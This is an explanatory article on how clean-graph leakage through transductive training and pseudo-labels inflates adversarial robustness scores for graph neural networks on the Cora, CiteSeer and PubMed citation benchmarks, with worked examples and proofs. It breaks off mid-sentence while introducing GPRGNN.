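# Clean-graph leakage in robustness benchmarks built on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed

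## The three citation graphs and how robustness is tested on them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that predicts a node's label from its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. Someone who can add or remove links can therefore change the prediction without changing the node itself. Researchers have proposed many such attacks and many defences, and they often test the defences on three small citation networks: Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. Clean-graph leakage can affect the results of these tests. The clean graph is the node features and links before an attacker changes anything. If information about the clean test nodes or their links reaches the model, it may do well on the altered graph partly because it has retained information from the clean one.

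Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, examined the flaw in adversarial training, a family of defences that attack the graph afresh at each training step. They listed eight earlier works that applied adversarial training to GNNs, and all eight had given the model access to the clean test nodes during training. The earlier works did so because the benchmarks, designed for a purpose unrelated to attacks, were set up that way.

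### Node classification and the graph convolution

The task on all three graphs is node classification. Each node is a document, each link is a citation, and each label is the document's topic. Two matrices describe the graph. Each row of the feature matrix $X$ is a bag-of-words vector for one node, which records the vocabulary words that occur in the document but not their order. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where a citation connects two documents and a 0 elsewhere. $A$ is symmetric because the direction of citations is usually ignored. Only a few nodes are labeled, and the model has to predict the labels of the rest.

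Most work on robust GNNs uses the graph convolutional network (GCN) or a close variant of it. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, defined one layer of a GCN as

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds a row of numbers for each node, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$, and $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts. $\tilde{A}$ is $A$ with ones added on the diagonal, which link each node to itself so that its own features count too. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde{d}_i$ is node $i$'s number of links plus one. The function $\sigma$ is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For node $i$, the layer multiplies every neighbour's row by $W^{(l)}$, scales the result for neighbour $j$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}$,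 and sums the results.

Take a node $v$ with three neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$, which have 3, 8 and 15 links of their own. Counting self-connections, $\tilde{d}$ is 4 for $v$ and 4, 9 and 16 for the neighbours. The weights are therefore 1/4 for $v$ itself, 1/4 for $a$, 1/6 for $b$ and 1/8 for $c$. Suppose that for one hidden unit the multiplication by $W$ yields 2 for $v$, 4 for $a$, 3 for $b$ and −8 for $c$. The sum is

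$$\tfrac{1}{4}(2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(3) + \tfrac{1}{8}(-8) = 1,$$

and ReLU leaves it at 1. Now an attacker links $v$ to a node $e$ that previously had three links and whose value is also −8. Both $v$ and $e$ now have $\tilde{d} = 5$. All the old weights shrink a little, the new neighbour enters with weight 1/5, and the sum comes to 0.40 + 0.89 + 0.45 − 0.89 − 1.60 = −0.75. ReLU turns that into 0. One added link has switched the unit off, although the text of document $v$ is exactly what it was.

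Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers and turned the output into class probabilities, so a node's prediction depends on everything within two links of it. Their training loss counts errors only on labelled nodes, but the predictions for those nodes also draw on the features of nearby nodes, some of which are test nodes. Each training step also runs over the whole graph at once. Training therefore uses the features and links of test nodes, but not their labels.

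### Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed

The table gives the sizes that Kipf and Welling reported and the standard split into training, validation and test nodes listed in *From Cluster Assumption to Graph Convolution* (2023).

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Classes | Features | Training nodes | Validation nodes | Test nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 140 | 500 | 1,000 |
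| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 120 | 500 | 1,000 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |

The three graphs date back to 2008 research on collective classification, the problem of labelling linked items jointly. The split comes from *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016) and is known as Planetoid, after the method introduced in that paper. Yang et al. drew 20 nodes per class at random as labelled data and 1,000 nodes as test data, and treated the rest as unlabelled. Kipf and Welling kept those splits and added 500 labelled validation nodes for choosing settings such as the dropout rate and the number of hidden units. They tuned these settings on Cora alone and used the same ones for CiteSeer and PubMed.

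Labels are scarce by design, covering about 5% of nodes on Cora, under 4% on CiteSeer and 0.3% on PubMed. The training, validation and test sets together contain 1,640 of Cora's nodes, and the remaining 1,068 stay in the graph as unlabelled context. On PubMed, 18,157 nodes remain. Counting each link at both ends, nodes have an average of about 4 links on Cora, 2.8 on CiteSeer and 4.5 on PubMed, so changing a handful of links can replace most of the information a GCN receives from a typical document's neighbourhood.

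### One name, several graphs

Papers sometimes use the same dataset name for different graphs, so it helps to check which graph each paper used before comparing robustness figures. "Cora" usually means the 2,708-node graph above, but some papers use it for a larger graph with 19,793 nodes. Cora-ML is a third graph. NetKit, a toolkit for classification in networked data, distributes a dataset called "CoRA" in two versions, one with citation links only and one that also links papers with a shared author. The number of documents in CiteSeer also varies slightly, between 3,312 and 3,327.

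Preprocessing also varies. Gosch and colleagues keep only the largest connected component of each dataset, meaning the largest group of nodes in which every node can reach every other along links. This drops isolated documents and small disconnected groups, so their Cora is smaller than the one in the table. In their transductive experiments, they sample 20 nodes per class for training and 20 for validation instead of using the Planetoid split, and they test on all remaining nodes.

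Confusing Cora with Cora-ML can change a result by more than the gain reported for many defences. In one comparison, an ordinary GCN classified 44.1% of test nodes correctly on Cora and 38.0% on Cora-ML under the same type of attack, with the attacker allowed to change 25% of the links. On the clean graphs, accuracy was higher on Cora-ML, at 82.5% compared with 79.9% on Cora.

### What reaches the model in training

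In the transductive setting, the model trains on a graph that includes the test nodes but not their labels. In the inductive setting, the training graph excludes the test nodes and their links, which are added only at evaluation.

| Information about the test nodes | Available in transductive training | Available in inductive training |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Yes | No |
| Links | Yes | No |
| Labels | No | No |

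Yang and colleagues stated that they trained their inductive methods on the labelled and unlabelled data, and their transductive methods on the same data plus the test data without labels. They also gave the standard reason for preferring transductive training, which is that a model can usually do better if it can use the unlabelled test data.

Their own results support this only in part. On Cora, the transductive version of Planetoid reached 75.7% accuracy against 61.2% for the inductive version, but on CiteSeer and PubMed the inductive version was ahead by 1.8 and 1.5 percentage points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to test data, because the transductive version also learns a separate vector for each node, while the inductive version computes that vector from the node's features.

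Using all the text and citations is legitimate in the original task, transductive classification, which asks for the missing labels of one fixed graph. An archivist who has 2,708 papers, topic labels for 140 of them and no plans to acquire more has every reason to do so. With $m$ of the $n$ nodes labelled, the goal is to minimise the number of errors on the other $n - m$. In the inductive problem, the model has to do well on average over nodes that have not yet been drawn. The social network Reddit is a common benchmark for this problem. *From Cluster Assumption to Graph Convolution* lists 152,410 training nodes for Reddit and 55,334 test nodes that are hidden during training.

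The experimenter decides whether to use a GCN transductively or inductively, because the architecture allows both. A GCN applies the same weight matrices to every node, so it can run on any graph whose nodes have the same kind of features, including one created after training. An experimenter can therefore train a GCN on one version of Cora and run it on an altered version.

### Evasion and poisoning

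Attacks on graphs differ in when they make their changes. A poisoning attack alters the data before training, so the model learns from corrupted input. An evasion attack alters the graph after training, to cause wrong predictions from a model that learned on clean data. Clean-graph leakage is chiefly a concern for evasion tests, because the experimenter deliberately trains on the clean graph. In a poisoning test, the model should be trained only on the corrupted graph, unless the clean one gets in some other way.

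Either kind of attacker may change features, links or both. Most of the adversarial-training work at issue concerns links, and in that case the attacker replaces $A$ with some $\tilde{A}$ and leaves $X$ alone. (The tilde here marks an attacked matrix. In the GCN formula it marked added self-connections; the literature uses it for both.)

### Budgets

An attacker with unlimited changes could replace the whole graph, so every test sets a perturbation budget. A global budget $\Delta$ limits how many links the attacker may add or remove across the graph, and a local budget $\Delta_i$ limits the changes at node $i$. For a clean graph $G = (X, A)$, the set of permitted graphs $\mathcal{B}(G)$ contains every altered graph within the budgets that apply. It normally includes $G$ itself, since the attacker may change nothing.

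Papers usually state the global budget as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller than it is. For Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues report that 5% of the links is 798 changes and that the average degree, the number of links per node, is 5.68. The attacker may therefore make about 140 times as many changes as an average node has links.

The 798 appears to count every link twice. If 798 is 5%, the total is 15,960. Dividing that by 5.68 gives about 2,810 nodes, which is the right size for the largest connected component of Cora-ML, so 15,960 is most likely the sum of all the nodes' degrees. Each link contributes to two degrees, and the graph would then have about 7,980 links. The formula that the same paper gives for its experiments does halve the sum:

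$$\Delta = \left\lfloor \varepsilon \cdot \sum_{u \in T} \frac{d_u}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage, $T$ is the set of nodes under attack and $d_u$ is the degree of node $u$. With every node in $T$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this comes to 399 changes. That is still about 70 times the average degree, and most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, so the point about excessive power survives the correction. An attacker who spends the budget on chosen targets could make three changes at each of 133 nodes, enough to outnumber the original links of most of them.

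The formula's percentage is a share of the links of the nodes under attack. If the target is a random tenth of Cora-ML, about 281 nodes of average degree, then 5% permits roughly 40 changes. If a paper instead takes 5% of the whole graph's links and lets the attacker concentrate on the same tenth, the attacker gets about ten times as many changes, though both budgets are reported as 5%.

Local budgets limit the concentration directly by capping the changes at each node. Gosch and colleagues set the cap at half the node's degree, rounded down, for all their datasets except the much larger arXiv citation graph. A node with five links can then undergo two changes, and a node with three links can undergo one. A node with a single link can undergo none, and the attacker can't link other nodes to it either, because a new link counts against the budgets of both nodes.

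The gradient-based attack PR-BCD (Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent) has only a global budget, which limits the total number of edge changes. LR-BCD (Locally constrained Randomized Block Coordinate Descent) also has a local budget, which limits the changes at each node. In an inductive evaluation with a global budget of 25%, an ordinary GCN on Cora-ML kept 38.0% accuracy under PR-BCD and 48.5% under LR-BCD. The same model can therefore appear about 10 percentage points more robust when the attack has a local budget. Clean-graph leakage does not contribute to this difference because the evaluation was inductive.

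### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test nodes classified correctly on the attacked graph. Since the attacker wants that share to be as small as possible, the ideal definition takes the worst permitted graph:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f) = \min_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \; \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{i \in T} \mathbb{1}\left[f(\tilde{G})_i = y_i\right].$$

Here $f(\tilde{G})_i$ is the model's prediction for node $i$ on the attacked graph, $y_i$ is the true label, $T$ is the test set, and the bracket is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Ordinary accuracy is the same expression with the clean graph $G$ in place of the minimum, so robust accuracy can't exceed it if the attacker is allowed to leave the graph unchanged. If the two are equal, no attack within the budget lowers the model's accuracy, though that accuracy may still be poor.

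No one can check every permitted graph, because even Cora has more than 3.6 million pairs of nodes that an attacker could link or unlink, and a few hundred such changes can be combined in far too many ways to enumerate. Experimenters instead run an attack such as PR-BCD and report accuracy on the altered graph it returns. This accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst case, and a weak attack leaves it too high. Much of the literature has rightly focused on that problem, but another input to the formula also deserves attention, which is the information $f$ already contains about $G$.

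In a transductive evasion test, the experimenter trains $f$ on the clean graph, including the test nodes, and then fixes the weights. The attacker picks $\tilde{G}$, and the experimenter scores the model on the same test nodes. This threat model makes sense for a graph that keeps changing after training. A citation database, for example, takes in new papers every week, and some of the new citations may be fraudulent. A useful model has to respond to the genuine changes while resisting the malicious ones.

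When robustness is tested this way on Cora, the graph undergoes no genuine changes, such as new papers or references. Gosch and colleagues observed that altering the graph after training strictly speaking makes this an inductive problem, but a peculiar one in which only the attacker changes the graph. A model that kept a copy of the clean training graph could therefore ignore every change without losing any accuracy.

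## Why remembering the clean graph gives perfect robustness

Gosch and colleagues turned the idea of a retained copy into an explicit defence. Their algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ takes any trained GNN $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and puts a memory in front of it. The memory holds the training graph $G$. Whatever graph $\tilde{G}$ arrives at test time, the memory discards it and passes $G$ to the GNN instead. If $\tilde{f}_\theta$ is the GNN with this memory, then

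$$\tilde{f}_\theta(\tilde{G}) = f_\theta(G) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G).$$

(The tilde on $f$ marks the added memory, while the tilde on $G$ still marks an attacked graph.) The defence needs no extra training and does not try to detect attacks. The memory replaces both the features and the links, so it works against changes to either, whatever the attacker's budget.

### An example with six papers

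Suppose papers 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to one another, as are papers 4, 5 and 6, with no links between the two groups. The task is to separate papers on neural networks from papers on learning theory. Papers 1 and 4 have labels, and the other four are test papers. Paper 5 is about neural networks, but all its links go to theory papers.

The classifier is a single GCN layer with one output and no ReLU. It labels a paper "neural networks" if the score is positive and "theory" if it is negative. Multiplying each paper's features by the trained weights gives the values 3, 1 and −1 for papers 1 to 3, and −1, −2 and −6 for papers 4 to 6. Every paper has two links, so $\tilde{d}$ is 3 and the layer multiplies each value in the sum by 1/3. Each paper's score is therefore the average of the values in its group, which is 1 for papers 1 to 3 and −3 for papers 4 to 6.

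Now an attacker links paper 3 to paper 6, which raises $\tilde{d}$ to 4 for both. The new score of paper 3 is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{12}}(3 + 1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(-6) = -0.25 + 1.15 - 1.50 = -0.60,$$

and the prediction flips from neural networks to theory.

| Paper | Use | True topic | Clean score | GCN score after the attack | Score with the storing defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
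| 1 | Training | Neural networks | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Test | Neural networks | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Test | Neural networks | 1.00 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Training | Theory | −3.00 | −2.73 | −3.00 |
| 5 | Test | Neural networks | −3.00 | −2.73 | −3.00 |
| 6 | Test | Theory | −3.00 | −2.62 | −3.00 |

The ordinary GCN gets three of the four test papers right on the clean graph and two after the attack. No other single change to the links makes it misclassify more papers. The storing defence gets three right in both cases. It still misclassifies paper 5 because its GCN misclassifies that paper on the clean graph.

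### Clean error equals error under attack

The formal statements count errors instead of correct answers, and the test set is all the unlabelled nodes. The clean error $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f)$ is the number of those nodes that a model $f$ misclassifies on the clean graph. The error under attack $\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f)$ is the largest number it misclassifies on any graph in $\mathcal{B}(G)$.

Proposition 1 says that in transductive node classification, adding the memory to any GNN $f_\theta$ leaves its clean error as it was and brings its error under attack down to the same number:

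$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(\tilde{f}_\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde{f}_\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta).$$

Both equalities follow from the definition of the memory. On the clean graph, the memory replaces $G$ with itself, so the two models make the same predictions and the same errors. On an attacked graph, the model with the memory still returns $f_\theta(G)$. Its number of errors is therefore the same for every permitted graph, and the attacker cannot increase it. In the six-paper example, all three quantities equal 1, while the GCN without the memory has an error under attack of 2 when the attacker may make one change.

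A GNN is "perfectly robust" here if attacks don't reduce its accuracy, even if that accuracy is low. Such a GNN that labels 40% of the test nodes correctly on the clean graph would still label exactly 40% correctly under every attack.

### The memory also solves the min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for weights that make the error under attack as small as possible. This is a min-max problem, also called a saddle-point problem: the defender minimises over $\theta$ a quantity that the attacker maximises over graphs. It is hard to solve directly, and attacking the graph afresh at each training step only approximates a solution. Proposition 2 says that the storing defence gives an optimal solution without any of this. It makes two assumptions, that $\theta^*$ minimises the ordinary clean error and that $G \in \mathcal{B}(G)$, meaning that the attacker may leave the graph unchanged.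 Then $\theta^*$ is also the best choice of weights for the GNN with the memory, and

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta) \ge \mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*}).$$

No choice of weights for the GNN alone, including weights found by adversarial training, gives a lower error under attack than the best ordinary GNN with a memory of the clean graph in front of it. The proof has four steps.

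1. Take any weights $\theta$. Since $G$ is one of the graphs the attacker may choose, the worst permitted graph is at least as bad as $G$, so $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta) \le \mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta)$.
2. This holds for the weights that minimise the right-hand side too, and the smallest clean error can't exceed the clean error at those weights. Hence $\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta) \le \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta)$.
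3. By Proposition 1, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde{f}_\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)$ for every $\theta$. The same weights therefore minimise both, and $\theta^*$ minimises the right-hand side by assumption. This gives $\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)$, the smallest error under attack that any weights behind the memory can reach.
4. Putting the result of step 3 into the inequality of step 2 gives the proposition.

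Only step 1 uses the assumption about the unchanged graph. Without it, a model could do badly on the clean graph and well on every graph the attacker is allowed to produce, and the clean graph would then be the wrong one to store. Gosch and colleagues consider the assumption natural because the permitted set is supposed to contain the graphs close to the clean one, which seems reasonable. Proposition 1 doesn't need the assumption.

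The other assumption is hard to meet because the clean error is a sum over test nodes, whose labels the learner doesn't have. The learner therefore can't compute $\theta^*$ from the training data and can only approximate it by ordinary training on the labelled nodes. In practice, Proposition 2 means that remembering the clean graph removes the adversarial part of the problem, but the learner must still label the clean graph well.

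Both propositions concern a model deliberately given a memory of the clean graph. They show that a model can score perfectly in this kind of test, but an ordinary GNN may still fall far short. *EvA* (2025), which introduces an attack based on evolutionary search, includes transductive results for a GCN on Cora-ML. Under PR-BCD, the GCN's accuracy was 79.5% when the attacker could change 1% of the links and 65.5% at 10%, a drop of 14 percentage points even though it had seen the clean test nodes during training. Access to the clean graph inflates a result only to the extent that the model uses it, and pseudo-labels are an effective way to use it.

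### Why the argument fails on nodes not yet drawn

In the inductive setting the defender doesn't know in advance which graph the test will use. Gosch and colleagues model this as a growing graph. The defender trains on $G$, and a larger graph $G'$ then comes from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that depends on $G$. Only the new nodes, collected in a set $I$, count towards the error. With $\ell_{0/1}$ equal to 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the error under attack is

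$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(G', y') \sim \mathcal{D}(G, y)} \left[ \max_{\tilde{G}' \in \mathcal{B}(G')} \sum_{i \in I} \ell_{0/1}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G}')_i, y'_i\big) \right].$$

The defender fixes the weights and the contents of any memory before the new nodes arrive. The attacker then picks the worst permitted version of $G'$, and the errors on the new nodes are averaged over all possible arrivals.

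Step 1 of the proof still holds after this change, because the attacker can choose to do nothing and so the worst-case attack can't reduce the error. Proposition 1 fails because the memory would have to supply the GNN with the clean $G'$ to make the predictions immune to the attack, and the defender filled the memory before $G'$ existed. A single stored graph can't match every graph that might be drawn.

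A seventh paper makes the difficulty concrete. It is about neural networks, its features give the value −1, and it cites papers 1 and 2. On the clean enlarged graph its score is $-\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt{12}} = 0.82$, which is correct. An attacker then links it to paper 6. Papers 1, 2, 6 and 7 now all have $\tilde{d} = 4$, and the score becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(-1 + 3 + 1 - 6) = -0.75.$$

The original storing defence outputs predictions for the six old papers and none for paper 7. A repaired version could restore the stored links among the old papers and accept paper 7's links as they arrive, but then it gets −0.75 and the wrong answer, just like the GCN without a memory. Nothing in the stored graph shows that the links to papers 1 and 2 are genuine and the link to paper 6 is not. A defence could reject the link to paper 6 because the two texts have little in common, but that rule about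 what genuine citations look like would have to work on papers the defender had never seen.

A stored copy of the clean graph still helps somewhat when the graph grows. In a two-layer GNN, changes among the old papers can affect paper 7 through its neighbours, and the stored copy would undo them. Gosch and colleagues' formulation also covers two other cases. If existing nodes change over time, restoring old links would erase genuine changes along with malicious ones. If the test graph is drawn independently of $G$, the stored copy is useless.

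There is only one Cora graph, so an experimenter can't draw new papers from a distribution. As a substitute, they can hide some of the existing papers until the model's weights are fixed.

### Transductive learning without clean test inputs

Work outside graph learning shows that transductive learning and robustness tests can be compatible. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) proves that receiving the whole test set before labeling any of it can help a learner against an attacker.

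The difference is which version of the test set the learner receives. In their setting, training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. The attacker, who knows the data and the learning algorithm, replaces each test input $x$ with some $z$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{U}(x)$. The learner then receives the altered test inputs and has to label the whole batch without ever seeing the originals.

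For each altered input $z$, the learner considers $\mathcal{U}^{-1}(z)$, the set of all originals that the attacker could have turned into $z$. It then looks for a predictor that gives every possible original of a training example the correct label, and gives every possible original of a test input the same label as the input itself. The test input's true original is one of these, so it gets the same label as the altered input even though the learner doesn't know which point it is. By an ordinary statistical argument, a predictor that is right on the training originals is probably also right on most of the test originals.

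Suppose the inputs are numbers, the attacker can shift each by at most 1, and the predictor is a threshold that separates low from high. If a test input is 5 after the attack, its original lies between 4 and 6, so the learner avoids thresholds in that interval. If the original was 4, the learner has avoided thresholds up to 2 away from it, because it couldn't see the original. In its strongest form, the guarantee against shifts of 1 therefore requires a threshold that would withstand shifts of 2.

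When such a predictor exists, the share of wrong labels on the altered test set is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than

$$\frac{\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}) \log_2(2n) + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and also of test examples, and $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available predictors can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds. With 1,000 examples in each set and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound comes to about 1.5% errors. The best inductive bound known when Montasser and colleagues wrote was exponential in the VC dimension, where theirs is linear, although the inductive bound is measured against the weaker attacker with shifts of 1. They attribute the advantage to the attacker having to commit to alterations of the entire batch, which the learner can then exploit.

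This helps, but the result is much weaker than Proposition 1. If no predictor withstands the larger changes, the guarantee weakens to roughly twice the error of the best predictor, plus a term that shrinks as $n$ grows. Montasser and colleagues also note cases where some predictor is perfectly robust to the permitted changes but none withstands the larger ones, and their learner fails. A learner with a copy of the clean test inputs would have none of these problems.

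The bounds don't apply to Cora, because they assume independent examples that the attacker alters one by one, whereas an added link affects two papers and their neighbours. But the comparison of what each learner receives still applies. The equivalent learner on a citation graph would be a model that trains on the attacked graph, including the test nodes, and never receives the clean one, as in a properly run poisoning test. Such a model is transductive but has no clean graph to remember. The flaw in the evasion tests is therefore access to the clean test inputs, which models usually get through transductive learning.

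### When the real graph is fixed

Someone with a fixed graph might reply that the storing defence is good practice. For example, an archivist whose collection will never grow can label the papers once, keep the results, and restore a backup if someone later tampers with the citation table. On this view, Proposition 1 describes a correct solution to the problem as posed, and the defence's perfect robustness is not a flaw.

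Gosch and colleagues answer that robustness to evasion matters mainly where the data can also change naturally, because only then is it realistic to suppose that an attacker made some of the changes. A model that discards every change would fail on the genuine ones, but this failure wouldn't show up in a test where all the changes are malicious.

The objection holds for the archivist. If the graph is fixed and its owner has a trusted copy, storing that copy takes fewer resources and is safer than using any robust GNN, and no published defence could improve on it. But this also means that the archivist has no use for a robustness benchmark. People who consult one want to know how well a model will perform after changes they can't easily reverse, so a score that a stored copy of the graph could match gives them little information. Gosch and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about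 the purpose of the benchmarks.

They credit Zheng and colleagues with mentioning the problem of remembered training data in 2021, for attacks that inject new nodes, and Scholten and colleagues with doing so in 2022, for robustness certificates. The argument has since gained some acceptance. *EvA* repeats it, warns that the transductive setting gives a false sense of robustness, and reports its transductive results only for completeness. But *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), which aims to compare attacks and defences fairly, uses a transductive setting to measure both evasion and poisoning. Given the propositions, a high evasion score in that benchmark could come from either robustness or memory of the clean graph, though they don't show that any model in it relied on memory.

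Many real graphs fall between the archivist's graph and one that changes completely. In a citation database, the reference list of a ten-year-old paper should hardly ever change, so the operator can reasonably store it and treat most later edits as errors. But papers that arrived this week have no trusted earlier version, so the operator needs a robust model for them. Testing on the old papers with the clean graph in memory doesn't show how well such a model would work.

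## How pseudo-labels and adversarial training store the clean graph in a model

The defence that stores the clean graph was devised for a proof. None of the eight adversarial-training papers that Gosch and colleagues reviewed achieved the perfect robustness it would have given. But ordinary training can have much of the same effect if a model learns from an earlier model's predictions on the clean graph. In this literature, those predictions usually come from self-training.

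### Self-training on the test nodes

Self-training is used when few labels are available. Cora, for example, has 140 labelled papers and 2,568 unlabelled ones. The experimenter trains an ordinary GNN on the labelled papers, then runs it on the whole graph to predict a topic for each unlabelled paper. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. The experimenter then trains a final model from fresh random weights on all 2,708 papers, treating the pseudo-labels, which make up about 95% of the labels, as if they were true.

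In a transductive experiment, the unlabelled papers include the test papers, so the labelling model's predictions carry information from the test papers' clean text and links. Training never uses the true test labels, which may be why the procedure attracted little suspicion.

Adversarial training on its own uses only the true labels. If nodes 1 to $m$ have labels and $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from its target, the objective is

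$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, y_i\big).$$

Gosch and colleagues train on the clean graph for the first ten rounds and then run a fresh 20-step attack on that graph in every round. They stop when the loss on the attacked validation nodes has not improved for 200 rounds.

Adding self-training extends the sum to the other $n - m$ nodes. With $f_{\theta'}$ for the labelling model and $f_\theta$ for the final one, the objective becomes

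$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, y_i\big) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, f_{\theta'}(G)_i\big) \right\}.$$

In the second sum, the final model predicts from the attacked graph $\tilde{G}$, but its target is the labelling model's prediction on the clean graph $G$. Training therefore pushes the final model to give that same prediction on every attacked graph.

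Suppose this succeeded completely, so that $f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i = f_{\theta'}(G)_i$ for every unlabelled node and every permitted graph. The final model would then make exactly the labelling model's clean errors, whatever the attacker did:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_{\theta'}).$$

This is the equality that Proposition 1 obtained with a stored copy, but here the weights do the storing.

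In the earlier six-paper example, the GCN's clean predictions give papers 2 and 3 the pseudo-label "neural networks" and papers 5 and 6 the pseudo-label "theory", which is wrong for paper 5. If all six texts differ, a network that takes only text as input can memorize these labels. When the attacker links paper 3 to paper 6, the network still labels paper 3 correctly and paper 5 incorrectly, so it scores three out of four, the same as the storing defence.

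A model trained on pseudo-labels stores the decisions that the clean links led to, but not the links themselves. It identifies each paper by its text features, so an attacker who can edit those features may still make it misclassify the paper. A stored copy of the graph would prevent this. Pseudo-labels can therefore come close to perfect robustness against changes to links, but there is no reason to expect the same against changes to features.

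### Xu and colleagues' defence and its successors

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, proposed the first optimisation-based adversarial training for GNNs. Gradient methods need quantities that can change gradually, but a link is either present or absent. The paper's PGD (projected gradient descent) attack therefore gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1 for how far the attacker has changed that pair. Each step moves the numbers in the direction that increases the model's errors, then reduces them if they exceed the budget. Finally, the attack treats the numbers as probabilities, draws 20 random sets of changes and keeps the most damaging set that fits the budget.

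For the defence, they ran this attack during the training of a GCN for 1,000 rounds and doubled the number of hidden units from 16 to 32 to give the network more capacity for the harder task. When the attacker could change 5% of the links, the share of misclassified test papers fell from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on CiteSeer, while the error rate on the clean graph hardly changed.

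The gain shrank quickly once the attack exceeded the budget used in training. On Cora, the GCN trained against a 5% budget misclassified 32.1% of test papers under a 10% budget, compared with 32.7% for an ordinary GCN. A model that had fully retained the clean predictions would have beaten the ordinary GCN at every budget, so this GCN retained them at most in part.

In their 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues fed the features of all nodes into the network and wrote their loss as a sum over all nodes, although only a few nodes had labels for training. They mention a separately trained model's predicted labels when describing their attacks, but they never use the term self-training. Gosch and colleagues described the defence as self-training. Someone reading the 2019 paper for its results could easily miss that the defence had targets for the test nodes.

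Seven of the eight papers on their list came from other projects. In 2019, Deng and colleagues and Feng and colleagues defended against changes to features, and Jin and Zhang defended against changes to both features and links. Xu and colleagues, in a second paper in 2020, and Chen and colleagues, in 2021, addressed changes to links. In 2022, Li and colleagues covered changes to both features and links, and Guo and colleagues tested both poisoning and evasion on links. All eight papers used the transductive setting. Only Xu and colleagues, in their two papers, trained directly on the min-max objective for links.

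Gosch and colleagues say that these works "usually" used self-training but don't go through them one by one, so their list doesn't show how much each model relied on the clean test nodes.

### Which part of the training produces the gain

When a defence combines two methods, each should also be tested alone. Gosch and colleagues did this by training a GCN on Cora normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. They used PGD as the attack, with a budget of 10% of the links.

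Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it raised robust accuracy only slightly, and adversarial training without pseudo-labels could leave the GCN less robust than normal training did. The same pattern held with other architectures, with a training budget of 5%, and on CiteSeer. The results appear as plots without a table of figures, so it is hard to compare the size of the gains with those in other work.

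They don't explain why adversarial training alone could do harm. The shortage of labels may be part of the reason. An attacker allowed to change ten per cent of Cora's links can make about 543 changes. If the attacker makes them all around the 140 labelled papers, each gets nearly four, about as many as an average paper has links. The GCN would then train on neighbourhoods that hold little genuine information. Pseudo-labels give the attack thousands of targets, so the same number of changes does far less damage to each.

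The comparison shows that the gain comes from self-training rather than adversarial training. Gosch and colleagues attribute this gain to clean test information leaking through the pseudo-labels. This is plausible, but the four results alone don't establish it. Self-training also gives the final model many more examples to learn from, which could make any classifier more stable, even on papers that neither model had seen. An experiment has to remove the test papers from training to tell the two effects apart.

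### A network that can stop using links

A GCN is badly suited to remembering pseudo-labels because its fixed weights for neighbours leave it no way to ignore links. Chien, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network*, introduced a more flexible network, GPRGNN. It begins with an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a neural network that takes only a node's own features as input. It then passes the MLP's output along the links $K$ times and adds up the results:

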